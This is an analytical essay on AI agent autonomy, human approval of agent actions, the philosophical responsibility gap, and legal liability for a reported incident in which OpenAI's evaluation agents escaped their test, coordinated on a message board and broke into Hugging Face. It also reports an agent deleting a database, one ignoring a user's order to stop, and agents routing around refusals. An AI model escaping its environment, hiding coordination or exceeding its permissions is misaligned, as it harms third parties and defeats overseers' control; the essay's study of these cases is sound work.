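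Caution about letting agents act alone can fade quickly, as shopping shows. According to the Hugging Face researchers, technology companies in early 2025 were holding back agents that could buy things on their own, because an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. By August 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) listed ordering and purchasing among the tasks that consumer agents increasingly perform.

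Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose a person always needs five minutes to check an agent's work. If the agent takes an hour, dropping the check cuts the job from 65 minutes to 60. If the agent takes five minutes, dropping the check halves the time, and if it takes thirty seconds, dropping the check makes the job eleven times faster. The temptation to remove the person therefore grows as agents get faster.

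The same arithmetic also supports the other side in some kinds of work. A three-year drug trial hardly gets shorter when a researcher stops spending an hour a day reviewing an AI's suggestions, so in work like this tools may deliver most of the benefit, as Aguirre believes they can. His case is much weaker for software and share trading, where human review can take up most of the time.

Karnofsky answered the economic objection by saying that anyone who launched a powerful agent to win a race would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that security measures should stop them. He didn't say who would enforce those measures against a large company. Aguirre would make autonomy expensive by law. A system strong in only one of his three properties would need no permission before training. One strong in two would need registration, a safety case and independent audits. One strong in all three would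 also need the government's approval before training and would carry strict liability for harm. A developer could then save time and money by leaving out autonomy. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption" of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. That seems right, so such a law would have to keep its costs high enough to offset savings from agents that grow every year.

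### A purchasing assistant gains autonomy

Scales of autonomy are meant to measure how far a design has moved from tool to agent. The Hugging Face researchers use five levels, based on how much the AI model controls what a program does. At the first level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches, and at the third, it picks which function to run and with what inputs. At the fourth, a multi-step agent also decides whether to continue, and at the fifth, the system writes and runs new code.

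Suppose an office manager uses an AI assistant to buy supplies.

| Stage | What the assistant does | What the manager decides | Does "tool" describe the design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Compares shops and recommends a chair | Whether to buy, and places the order | Yes |
| Acts after approval | Fills the basket and pays once the manager agrees | Whether this order goes ahead | Yes, if the manager really considers the order |
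| Reorders | Buys the same printer toner when stocks run low | The product, shop and maximum price, once | Nearly: it resembles a thermostat |
| Acts alone | Decides what the office needs, chooses the seller and pays | The budget and a general goal | No |

The five-level scale handles this example badly. An assistant that searches several shops and decides when to stop looking is already a multi-step agent, even if it only recommends a chair. Giving it a payment card lets it spend the company's money but doesn't move it up a level. The scale measures how much of the program the model controls, but a buyer also needs to know what the program can do to other people and their money.

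Under Karnofsky's definition, the assistant stops being a tool at the second stage, because the software then executes the purchase. That seems too strict for a single order. A manager who reads the item, price and seller before agreeing has made the decision, even if the software places the order. The word "tool" stops describing the design when the assistant can commit the office to a purchase that nobody has considered, chosen from a range that nobody listed. Even then, the assistant is the company's property, and the company may have to pay for whatever the assistant orders.

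Suggestions can influence the manager too. Gwern notes that a tool's summary may omit an important drawback or make an option look better than it is, and that people check less as they come to trust the system. A manager who always accepts the first recommendation has given the assistant much of the power it would have at the last stage.

### Hundreds of approvals a day

The second stage depends on the manager considering each order, which is easy with three orders a day. Yan tested how well 113 people who did not work in software handled eighteen requests. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Eleven of its actions were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

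Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of the actions that went too far. The figure falls to about 32% without one harmless-looking action, phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved. Some participants may have wanted what they approved, since a traveller might welcome $12 insurance that she hadn't requested. But seven of the 34 people in this group also let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling.

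Participants spent about eight seconds on each decision, and eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the result suggests how people approve actions when they are still fresh. Asking people less often did not make them stricter. In a second group, an AI reviewer cleared eight routine actions and passed on the other ten, and participants approved 46% of the excessive ones. People in a third group wrote their own rules beforehand but mostly chose "ask me", and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan did not randomly assign everyone in the third group, so that comparison is less certain.

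When there are hundreds of approval prompts, some people stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and computer files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, accepting the risk because the alternative was "hundreds of prompts per session". In 31, the prompt didn't show the user what would happen. It might show a command to run a script, but not what the script contained. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. One had refused several requests, but the agent kept going by another route.

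Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision needs. People lose track of what the system is doing and get less practice at the underlying work, so they are least prepared when something unusual happens. This position paper draws heavily on research into other kinds of automation and doesn't measure how fast the decline happens with agents. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a plan that the person must keep in mind.

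According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's data on deployed agents suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. This could be better oversight than clicking through every prompt, but only if the agent works slowly enough for someone to interrupt it, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only about nine seconds.

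Even a tireless supervisor who judges one step at a time could miss some harms. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, the purchasing assistant might place five orders of $190 each, all under a $200 limit, and spend $950 on something the manager would never have approved as a single order.

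A person who must approve hundreds of steps a day is therefore not providing real oversight, though the record of approvals can make that person look responsible. Mitchell and her two co-authors would save human attention for consequential decisions and group related actions so that a reviewer can judge them together. The purchasing assistant's five orders would then get a single review. They also suggest giving reviewers breaks, rotating them between tasks, and planting known errors to see whether they catch them. For example, a company could plant ten bad orders a month and count how many its manager approved.

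Some limits should hold even if nobody is paying attention or the agent disobeys. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it deleted messages from her real inbox and ignored her when she told it to stop. Her instruction hadn't removed its ability to delete them. A payment card that declines any purchase once the month's total reaches $500 would stop the purchasing assistant even if the manager had approved every order without reading it.

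## The responsibility gap

Limits such as a capped payment card reduce the harm an agent can do but don't prevent all of it. Suppose a developer tests an agent properly, a company gives it only the access it needs, and a user sets it a sensible task, but the agent still does serious damage in a way none of them expected. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, because a machine has caused harm and no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility for it. If these gaps exist, anyone who says that people answer for everything a tool does is either wrong about some cases or blaming people who don't deserve it.

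### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. He begins with ordinary devices. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns down the house, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Everyone knows what a candle does, and more complicated devices come with a manual. The user therefore knows what to expect and can control the result. Learning machines upset this arrangement because nobody can write down beforehand everything they will do. Laid out in premises, the argument runs as follows:

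1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines have too little knowledge and control to meet that condition.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So for some harms, nobody is responsible.

Most of the paper explains how makers lose control. A programmer who writes every line can inspect and correct the program, but a neural network stores what it has learned in numbers that nobody can read directly. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes to improve, so its errors are no longer always the programmer's errors. And an agent often acts where its maker can't see it, so the maker may not hear of a fault until much later.

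Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, as it was designed to, and that nobody could have predicted this delay.

Even before machines could learn, some harms were nobody's fault. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a Mars rover by radio through a sandstorm. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Matthias would blame nobody and let society bear the loss. He feared that learning machines would make such cases common, and he didn't think society would be willing to give up the machines.

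Today's agents fit the argument imperfectly. The lift kept learning after its sale, whereas most agents built on language models keep their trained settings fixed while they work, so a developer can test the same model customers will use. But the tests can't include every file, website and other agent the model will encounter. The argument depends only on people being unable to predict the behaviour, and it doesn't much matter whether the cause is learning on the job or unfamiliar surroundings.

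### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, explains why the machine itself can't be responsible, which Matthias says little about. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding them as prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so he looks for someone to charge in the pilot's place.

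The programmers may have warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and the more it learns from experience, the less its choices reflect the programmers' code. The commanding officer sent it into action, and Sparrow accepts that officers are responsible for artillery shells that land off target. But a shell doesn't choose its target. Sparrow thinks that if the officer's orders only influence what the weapon does, punishing the officer for its choice becomes unfair at some point. As for the machine, he argues that punishment requires suffering of a kind we would regret inflicting on the innocent. Docking a robot's wages or damaging its parts might satisfy a desire for revenge, but it would not be punishment.

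Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own choices that their commanders don't fully control them, but are too young to be blamed. He concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

That last requirement is specific to war. We let companies run delivery vans knowing that some accidents will be nobody's fault, and we could treat coding agents the same way. But the search for someone to blame also applies to them, with the developer in place of the programmers and the user or deployer in place of the officer.

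### Many hands

Investigators can also fail to find a culprit because too many people worked on the system. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this problem of "many hands" in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, extends her analysis to machine learning. One team chooses the data, another trains the model, and a third adapts it for a customer. Much of the code, and sometimes the model itself, comes from other companies. A bias can enter with the data and grow at each later stage.

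In Matthias's cases, nobody is to blame even when all the facts are known. When many hands are involved, somebody may well be to blame, but outsiders can't tell who. Cooper and colleagues call tracing harms through borrowed models "an addressable technical challenge", and better records would help. A full inquiry into the PocketOS case would probably find some blame, though it might be divided between four companies. There would be a real gap only if each company had acted reasonably and only the combination of what they did was dangerous.

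*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026), written a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, proposes that in chains like this one, whoever is free to refuse what they receive is responsible for accepting it. A language model only returns text, so responsibility for acting on it falls on the agent software around the model, and ultimately on that software's owner. The user then has "the final responsibility for using the entire chain".

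The rule gives definite answers, but they favour whoever comes early in the chain, usually the model's developer. A clerk at a bank can refuse to use an agent but cannot judge how the developer trained it. Burgess also admits that an agent's decision may be impossible to connect to any particular human, and suggests extending responsibility to the agents themselves in such cases.

### Blame, payment and explanation

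Whether there is a responsibility gap depends on which kind of responsibility is meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people frequently confuse responsibility with legal liability. People are morally to blame if they did wrong without a good excuse. They are legally liable if a court can make them pay or punish them. They have a duty to explain what happened and why if others are entitled to ask. Matthias says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap he describes look harder to close than it is.

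Legislators can close a gap in liability by changing the law. *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (Waltermann, 2021) describes such a gap in German contract law. If a company's software agent breaks a contract and the company shows that it violated no obligation itself, the other party bears the loss. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) lists several ways to compensate victims, including making one party liable for another's acts, dropping the requirement of fault, and setting up an insurance fund. Governments may not adopt such measures, however. Medsker and Virmani note that the European Commission has withdrawn its proposed directive on AI liability.

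John Danaher, a legal scholar, is more interested in a gap that money can't fill. When someone suffers harm, people want to punish whoever deserves it. He argues that as robots cause more harm, this desire will increasingly lack a proper target, because the robots can't deserve punishment and their makers often won't have been reckless or grossly negligent. He calls this the retribution gap. He compares it to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when fining the banks didn't satisfy the many people who wanted individual bankers punished.

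Danaher accepts that if nobody deserves punishment, it is not unjust that nobody receives it. But he worries that people will look for a culprit anyway and blame someone who doesn't deserve it. Tool framing seems especially prone to this danger because it implies that a human is always responsible.

The duty to explain is the easiest of the three to preserve, because it applies even when no one has done wrong. Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it and may impose sanctions. The forum might be a court, a regulator or a journalist. A company that took every reasonable precaution can still owe its customers a full account of how its agent lost their data.

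In 2021 Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, two philosophers of technology, divided the responsibility gap into four. In the first, which Matthias described, there may be nobody who deserves blame for a harm. In the second, the people using a system may be unable to understand their own decisions and explain them to one another. In the third, citizens may be unable to get an explanation from a public body. In the fourth, engineers and managers may not recognise, or feel moved by, their duty to prevent harm. A strict liability law does little about the second and third gaps, since a government office can pay compensation without explaining why its software refused someone a benefit.

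The answers differ from case to case:

| | Is anyone to blame? | Will anyone have to pay? | Who can explain what happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot gives wrong advice | Yes: the airline took too little care | Yes: a tribunal ordered it to | The airline |
| Matthias's lift strands an executive | Perhaps nobody | It depends on the contract and the country | The manufacturer, in part |
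| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably: OpenAI missed several warnings | Unsettled | OpenAI, which holds the logs |
| A carefully run agent deletes a customer's records | Perhaps nobody | Yes under strict liability, perhaps not otherwise | The deployer and developer, if they kept logs |
| An agent harms someone years after its owner's death | Perhaps nobody alive | Perhaps nobody | Perhaps nobody |

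Only the last row has a likely gap in all three columns.

### The decision to deploy

The weakest part of Matthias's argument is the claim that makers and operators have too little control. The lift's manufacturer couldn't predict what the lift would learn, but it could have added a rule that no passenger waits longer than ten minutes. People can often limit what a machine does without controlling exactly how it behaves. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising the dangers, but sets this aside as "a different point", though many critics consider it the main one.

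In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich objects to the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. A commander can't choose which target the weapon attacks but can choose whether to send it. If sending it was wrong, the commander is responsible for the result. The same reasoning would apply to a manager who gives an AI agent access to a live database.

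This explanation is incomplete, because parents also decide whether to have children, and we don't blame them for what those children do at forty. Sparrow uses much the same comparison to excuse the programmers. But being able to prevent something makes a person responsible only if they also have a reason to prevent it. Parents have good reasons to have children, no warning of any particular danger, and a duty to let them become independent. A company that deploys an agent can switch it off, and may have had warnings that gave it a reason to.

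Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers supports the same conclusion. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children and using them to fight. The judges didn't have to settle who was to blame for each shot a child had fired, because Lubanga's own decision to recruit and use the children was a serious crime. An officer who sends an uncontrollable weapon against people might likewise deserve severe blame for sending it.

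Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a machine to choose. Sparrow concedes that if a weapon's autonomy merely makes it unpredictable, the comparison with artillery may hold and the officer remains responsible. His argument depends on a stronger kind of autonomy, in which the weapon could have done otherwise, but he doesn't fully explain this "could" and writes that its nature must "remain somewhat mysterious". *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, calls it incoherent to say that a weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't morally responsible for them.

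Medsker and Virmani blame the word "autonomous" for much of the confusion. Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can adopt moral principles and act on them. Only the Kantian sense gives us a reason to blame the agent in place of its owner, and current agents are clearly autonomous only in the engineers' sense. This is a good answer to a company that cites its agent's autonomy to avoid blame. It doesn't fully answer Matthias, because he argued only that people couldn't foresee what the machine would do, which can be true of a machine with no moral capacities.

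Other critics question whether machines must be excluded from responsibility. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can take in new kinds of machine. We correct small children and dogs without thinking them fully to blame, and we could treat agents similarly, though retraining an agent doesn't compensate anybody. Waltermann makes a more practical legal argument that, because people construct legal responsibility, a legislature could assign it to a machine whatever the machine is like inside, and could hold the people behind it responsible too. That would answer the fear that a company might escape responsibility by blaming its robot, provided the law kept both responsible.

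### Five hundred steps

Suppose an agent needs 500 steps to complete a task, and each step has a 0.1% chance of exceeding what the user wanted. If the steps are independent, the chance that every step stays within bounds is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so there is about a 39% chance that the agent oversteps at least once. That chance would be about 10% with 100 steps and above 99% with 5,000. Reducing it to 1% for the 500-step task would require a chance of overstepping of about one in 50,000 per step.

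In practice, an agent's steps aren't independent. An agent that has misunderstood its task may overstep repeatedly. If the excesses are concentrated in a few runs, the share of runs with any excess could be lower than 39%, but those few runs would be worse. Most excesses will also be trivial, such as opening a file the agent didn't need.

Someone who starts such a task can foresee that something may go wrong but not what. Matthias argued that this kind of foresight doesn't help with responsibility, because even if we know that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors. Cooper and colleagues show how companies can use the same kind of number as an excuse. A developer that announces its skin cancer detector is 94% accurate can describe each missed cancer as an expected error and so claim that it isn't to blame.

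Foreseeing a harm in general terms is sometimes enough for blame. A driver who knows her brakes are worn doesn't know whom she will hit, but that doesn't excuse her. A vaccine maker may also know that its product will seriously harm about one person in a million, yet we don't blame it for that harm if the vaccine saves many more people. The driver is to blame because her risk was large and a garage could have removed it. So general foresight makes people blameworthy when the risk was unreasonable, given what they stood to gain and how easily they could have reduced it.

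On this test, a long task requires more care than a short one because the user knows that small risks add up. What people can foresee also depends on how many runs they see. A clerk who runs one 500-step task may reasonably expect it to go well. A company that runs a thousand of them a year should expect about 390 to include at least one excess, and the developer, who sees far more runs than any customer, should know which kinds are common. The person who gives the instruction may therefore know the least about the risks, which weakens the case for holding the user responsible for everything.

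The deployer can also partly foresee what might go wrong, because an agent's access limits the damage it can do. An agent that can only read a calendar might reveal an appointment, while one that can write to a live database might destroy it. A company that grants such access without keeping a separate backup can hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen the loss. This argument is weaker when agents find further access on their own, as PocketOS's agent did with a stray token and OpenAI's agents did on a larger scale.

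Long tasks also give people time to notice faults. Some of OpenAI's staff knew of the agents' message board two weeks before the break-in, so the company had more than a statistical reason to expect trouble, unlike the makers Matthias imagined, who would hear of a fault too late. A deletion that takes nine seconds leaves nobody time to notice, so the blame must rest on what people did beforehand, but if an agent runs for a week, its deployer can also be to blame for failing to check on it.

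Some disasters will still happen even though the risk was worth taking, the precautions were good, and people were watching. I would count these as real gaps in blame, though they resemble the rover in the sandstorm more than a collapse of moral responsibility. Cases in which somebody was slightly careless and the damage was enormous may be more common. Danaher argues that as machines become more independent, the blame their makers deserve may fall well short of the harm. An engineer who forgets to delete an old password has made the same mistake whether the agent that finds it deletes a test file or a hospital's records. We could make the engineer's employer pay for the whole loss, but the engineer doesn't deserve punishment in proportion to it.

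### What the gap means for the word "tool"

Danaher writes that if robots were little more than tools, there would be no risk of a responsibility gap, because the people controlling them would be responsible. Someone who calls every AI agent a tool can therefore seem to have assumed the problem away. On this reading, calling an agent a tool hides the gap, because we look for the person who was using it and stop once we find someone nearby.

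*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), by a group at Google DeepMind, gives the clearest case of a harm for which the search for a responsible person fails. It describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and causes harm years later. The agent might also consist of free code from contributors around the world, so no single developer stands out as responsible. The word "tool" implies a user, which this agent doesn't have.

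Leibo and colleagues would give such an agent a limited form of legal personhood. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an agent could face penalties without having a vote or being judged conscious. Their model is maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. Similarly, a court might seize an agent's money or order the "arrest" of its software.

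The comparison with ships supports less than its proponents want. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, explain that suits against ships and cargo give a court power over property whose owner is absent or unknown, but don't make the property responsible for anything. A 1941 American case was against 11¼ dozen packages of Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness, and the court was not treating the powders as persons. So a court could in principle seize an ownerless agent's money while the agent remained an object in law. Alexander and colleagues expect that classifying AI systems as objects will cause serious trouble for some future systems, but suits against ships don't show that the classification has already failed.

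On the other reading, tool framing closes the gap because we decide in advance who will answer for any harm, whether or not that person foresaw it or controlled the agent. In reply to Sparrow, Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. In medicine, Nyholm, Lang and a colleague argue that those involved in using opaque diagnostic systems should voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms that aren't, strictly speaking, their fault.

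Such a decision can settle who pays and who must explain. It can't make a careful person careless after the fact, but it can give that person new duties. A manager who has signed for an agent has promised to keep it under control and would be to blame for ignoring it. Danaher sees a similar advantage in holding senior managers responsible for their robots, much as military commanders are for their troops, because the managers would know the rule before they released anything.

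Whether it is fair to make someone accept responsibility for an AI agent's actions depends on who that person is. Medsker and Virmani use researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. This is often a junior operator whom the company has told to approve the system's actions, without the time or information to judge them. Blaming that operator would be worse than leaving the responsibility gap open. It would be much better to ask an executive who can cancel the project to accept responsibility for whatever the system does.

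Calling AI a tool can weaken or strengthen oversight, depending on how the word is used. When Andrew Ferguson says that agents did what people told them to do, he makes a factual claim that can hide a gap in responsibility. California's ban on the autonomy defence is a rule that applies whether or not anyone controlled the agent. Closing the gap in compensation would take a further decision to make someone pay even if they were not at fault.

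Closing the responsibility gap would also require someone who can be made to pay. If an agent keeps running after its owner dies, no one is left to take responsibility for it, but a company still rents it servers for a monthly fee. A court could order that company to switch the agent off. It is harder to decide whether the company should also have to compensate the agent's victims, since it wrote none of the agent's code and gave it no instructions.

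## Intent and fault when no person meant the harm

The company that rents servers to an ownerless agent never meant anyone harm, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant to harm Hugging Face. Many laws make liability depend on what a person intended, knew or ought to have known, so an agent's act may match the description of an offence even though no human had the state of mind it requires. Lawyers who want to close this gap can examine more closely what the people involved knew, or they can base liability on something else.

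### Four states of mind

The Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute from 1962 that many American states have drawn on, ranks fault in four levels. The table uses the example of a manager whose AI agent deletes a competitor's files.

| State of mind | What must be true of the manager | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wants the files gone | Tells the agent to delete them |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain that the agent will delete them | Sets a different task, having seen the agent delete such files every time |
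| Recklessness | Is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway | Has seen it happen twice and runs the agent again unchanged |
| Negligence | Is unaware of the risk, but a reasonable person would have noticed it | Never read the warnings that came with the agent |

Most serious crimes require one of the first three. For accidents, negligence is usually enough to make someone pay compensation.

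A company has no thoughts, so courts normally look at what its employees were thinking. If an engineer hacks a rival for the company's benefit, a court can treat the engineer's intent as the company's. An AI agent isn't an employee, and the law doesn't recognise it as having any intent that a court could attribute to anyone.

### What OpenAI's staff intended and knew

Intent is the hardest of the four to find in the Hugging Face case. The only attack OpenAI ordered was on programs in its own test, which it was free to attack. Criminal law sometimes carries intent over from one target to another, so someone who shoots at one person and kills a bystander is guilty of murder. But the shooter already intended a crime against the first person, while OpenAI had no unlawful intent to carry over.

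It is less clear whether OpenAI had knowledge, because different people knew different things. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint in LASST v. OpenAI, the lawsuit over the break-in, alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May and seized administrator control of an internal software service on 26 June. Some staff knew of the internet access and the message board by the end of June, but the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't heard about the board.

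American courts sometimes combine what different employees knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. Other courts have been more cautious about this, and combined knowledge might not be enough here anyway. OpenAI's staff collectively knew that agents were getting out, but it doesn't follow that they were practically certain the agents would break into another company. Some of what they knew is still in dispute. Senator Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September to ask when it had learned that its agents might be using other sites to coordinate, and why it hadn't disclosed this.

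The plaintiffs could also establish knowledge by proving wilful blindness. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that they allege OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. A court would need internal messages to tell whether someone left OpenAI's monitors off to avoid finding out, which is wilful blindness, or nobody thought to turn them on, which is carelessness.

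Recklessness fits better. OpenAI resumed the evaluations two days after taking the compromised service offline, and the complaint alleges that agents quickly built a new message board. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told OpenAI in a letter that it had been "reckless" to continue testing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. OpenAI can reply that it did not ignore the risk, because it repaired the service first, and that whoever approved the restart didn't know what the agents had been doing. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so much depends on what that person had read.

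Negligence is the easiest to argue, because ignorance is no defence to it. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss. As an invented example, if running the monitors and having someone read the alerts would have cost $20,000, and a break-in would cause $10 million of damage, then leaving the monitors off would be careless if the chance of a break-in that they would have prevented was above 0.2%. OpenAI already had the monitors, so B was probably small. After the alert of 27 June, it would be hard to defend a very low value for P.

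An English court would also look for a person or company at fault. In early 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, consulted on a draft statement about AI harms. The draft starts from the point that an AI system has no legal personality and therefore can't be liable. A claimant has to find a person or company that failed to take reasonable care.

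But a negligence claim needs a victim willing to bring it. Tyler Whitmer, who founded the group behind the lawsuit, calls Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and says there are "structural reasons" why it has done nothing, but he didn't say what they were. A company that hosts AI models may have reasons not to sue one of the largest AI developers.

### Ohm's substitution

Paul Ohm told the Senate hearing of 30 September 2026 to read "OpenAI employee" in place of "AI agent" in the incident reports. He said the resulting indictment would contain "the defendant's own confession of guilt". The confession comes from the agents' written reasoning. The complaint cites METR's finding that some agents recognised their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" and that agents made no attempt to tell a human. Another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If an employee had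 written those words, a prosecutor would have evidence of knowledge, which the case against OpenAI lacks.

The substitution shows that the acts themselves would be crimes, but the human state of mind that would go with them is missing. It doesn't show that OpenAI is guilty of hacking, and Ohm didn't say it was. He told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit the hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

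One can object that substituting "employee" for "AI agent" assumes what is in dispute, because the word "employee" implies a mind. If "AI agent" is replaced with "OpenAI's software" instead, the same reports read like an account of a dangerous product. The events are the same under either wording, but a lawyer who thinks of the agent as an employee will probably turn to the hacking statutes, where the company can reply that no human intended the harm. That reply is often irrelevant in product liability, which is where a lawyer would look if the agent were described as software.

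### Why the federal hacking law may miss the company

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main federal hacking law in the United States. Its central offences apply to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. One of them punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if the unauthorised access was intentional. A prosecutor who proved that OpenAI had been reckless in July would still lack the intentional access that the offence requires.

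In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program designed to copy itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines across the early internet. Morris appealed his conviction, arguing that the government had to prove he intended the damage. The court upheld it in 1991, holding that intending the unauthorised access was enough. The CFAA can therefore apply to someone whose software did far more harm than planned. OpenAI's case differs because the company meant its agents to stay inside the test, whereas Morris meant his program to get onto other people's computers.

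The Justice Department's guidance for prosecutors makes a charge harder still. Johnson reports that they must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, said he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute. He also doubted that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that by 13 October California's attorney general had opened an inquiry but nobody had brought criminal charges.

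Victims can also sue for compensation under the CFAA, but they have to prove the same violation. The last sentence of the civil provision bars any suit under it for the negligent design or manufacture of computer software, which could matter a good deal for AI agents. Tool framing works against the victim here, because the statute excludes a claim that an agent is badly designed software. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm wants Congress to amend the act so that people can sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack. Congress would have to remove that last sentence or draft the amendment so that the sentence doesn't apply.

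### Does a company know better the second time?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in privacy, cybersecurity and AI, thinks the company behind the first incident could say it didn't know its agents could do such a thing. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju told Johnson, "we can't say that anymore." Kajunju concedes that applying the CFAA this way could be complicated.

Companies didn't always learn of the incidents in the order they happened, and the order in which they learned of them matters here. Mills dates OpenAI's intrusion into an Australian government health website to around September, which would make it look as if OpenAI had ignored an earlier lesson. Bot Mutiny dates it to June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. If June is right, the intrusion helps show that OpenAI knew the risk in July only if someone at the company had noticed the intrusion by then.

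Fault is harder to judge when a company runs an agent many times. Suppose one evaluation run in a thousand ends with an agent entering somebody else's system, and a company plans 10,000 independent runs. The chance of at least one intrusion is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995%. The company is practically certain that a break-in will happen, though it can't say which run will cause it or who the victim will be. On a literal reading of the Model Penal Code, this practical certainty looks like knowledge.

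Courts are unlikely to accept this reasoning without limits. A firm that builds enough bridges can be practically certain that a worker will die on one of them, but nobody charges it with knowingly killing that worker. As with the vaccine maker, the firm's fault depends on whether the risk was reasonable, which is the test for recklessness and negligence. Kajunju's argument therefore seems right about awareness of the risk, and it would make a company's claim of surprise very hard to believe. It is weaker at establishing the intentional access that the CFAA requires, because a company that expects a break-in and tries to prevent it doesn't intend it.

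### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed its suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026, with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. The suit relies on California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or "causes [it] to be accessed." This wording suits AI agents better than the federal wording because a company can cause an intrusion without carrying it out itself, but the law still requires the company to have acted knowingly.

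California's ban on the autonomy defence stops OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted by themselves, but it doesn't establish that anyone at the company knew what the agents were doing. OpenAI could accept full responsibility for the agents' conduct and still deny that knowledge.

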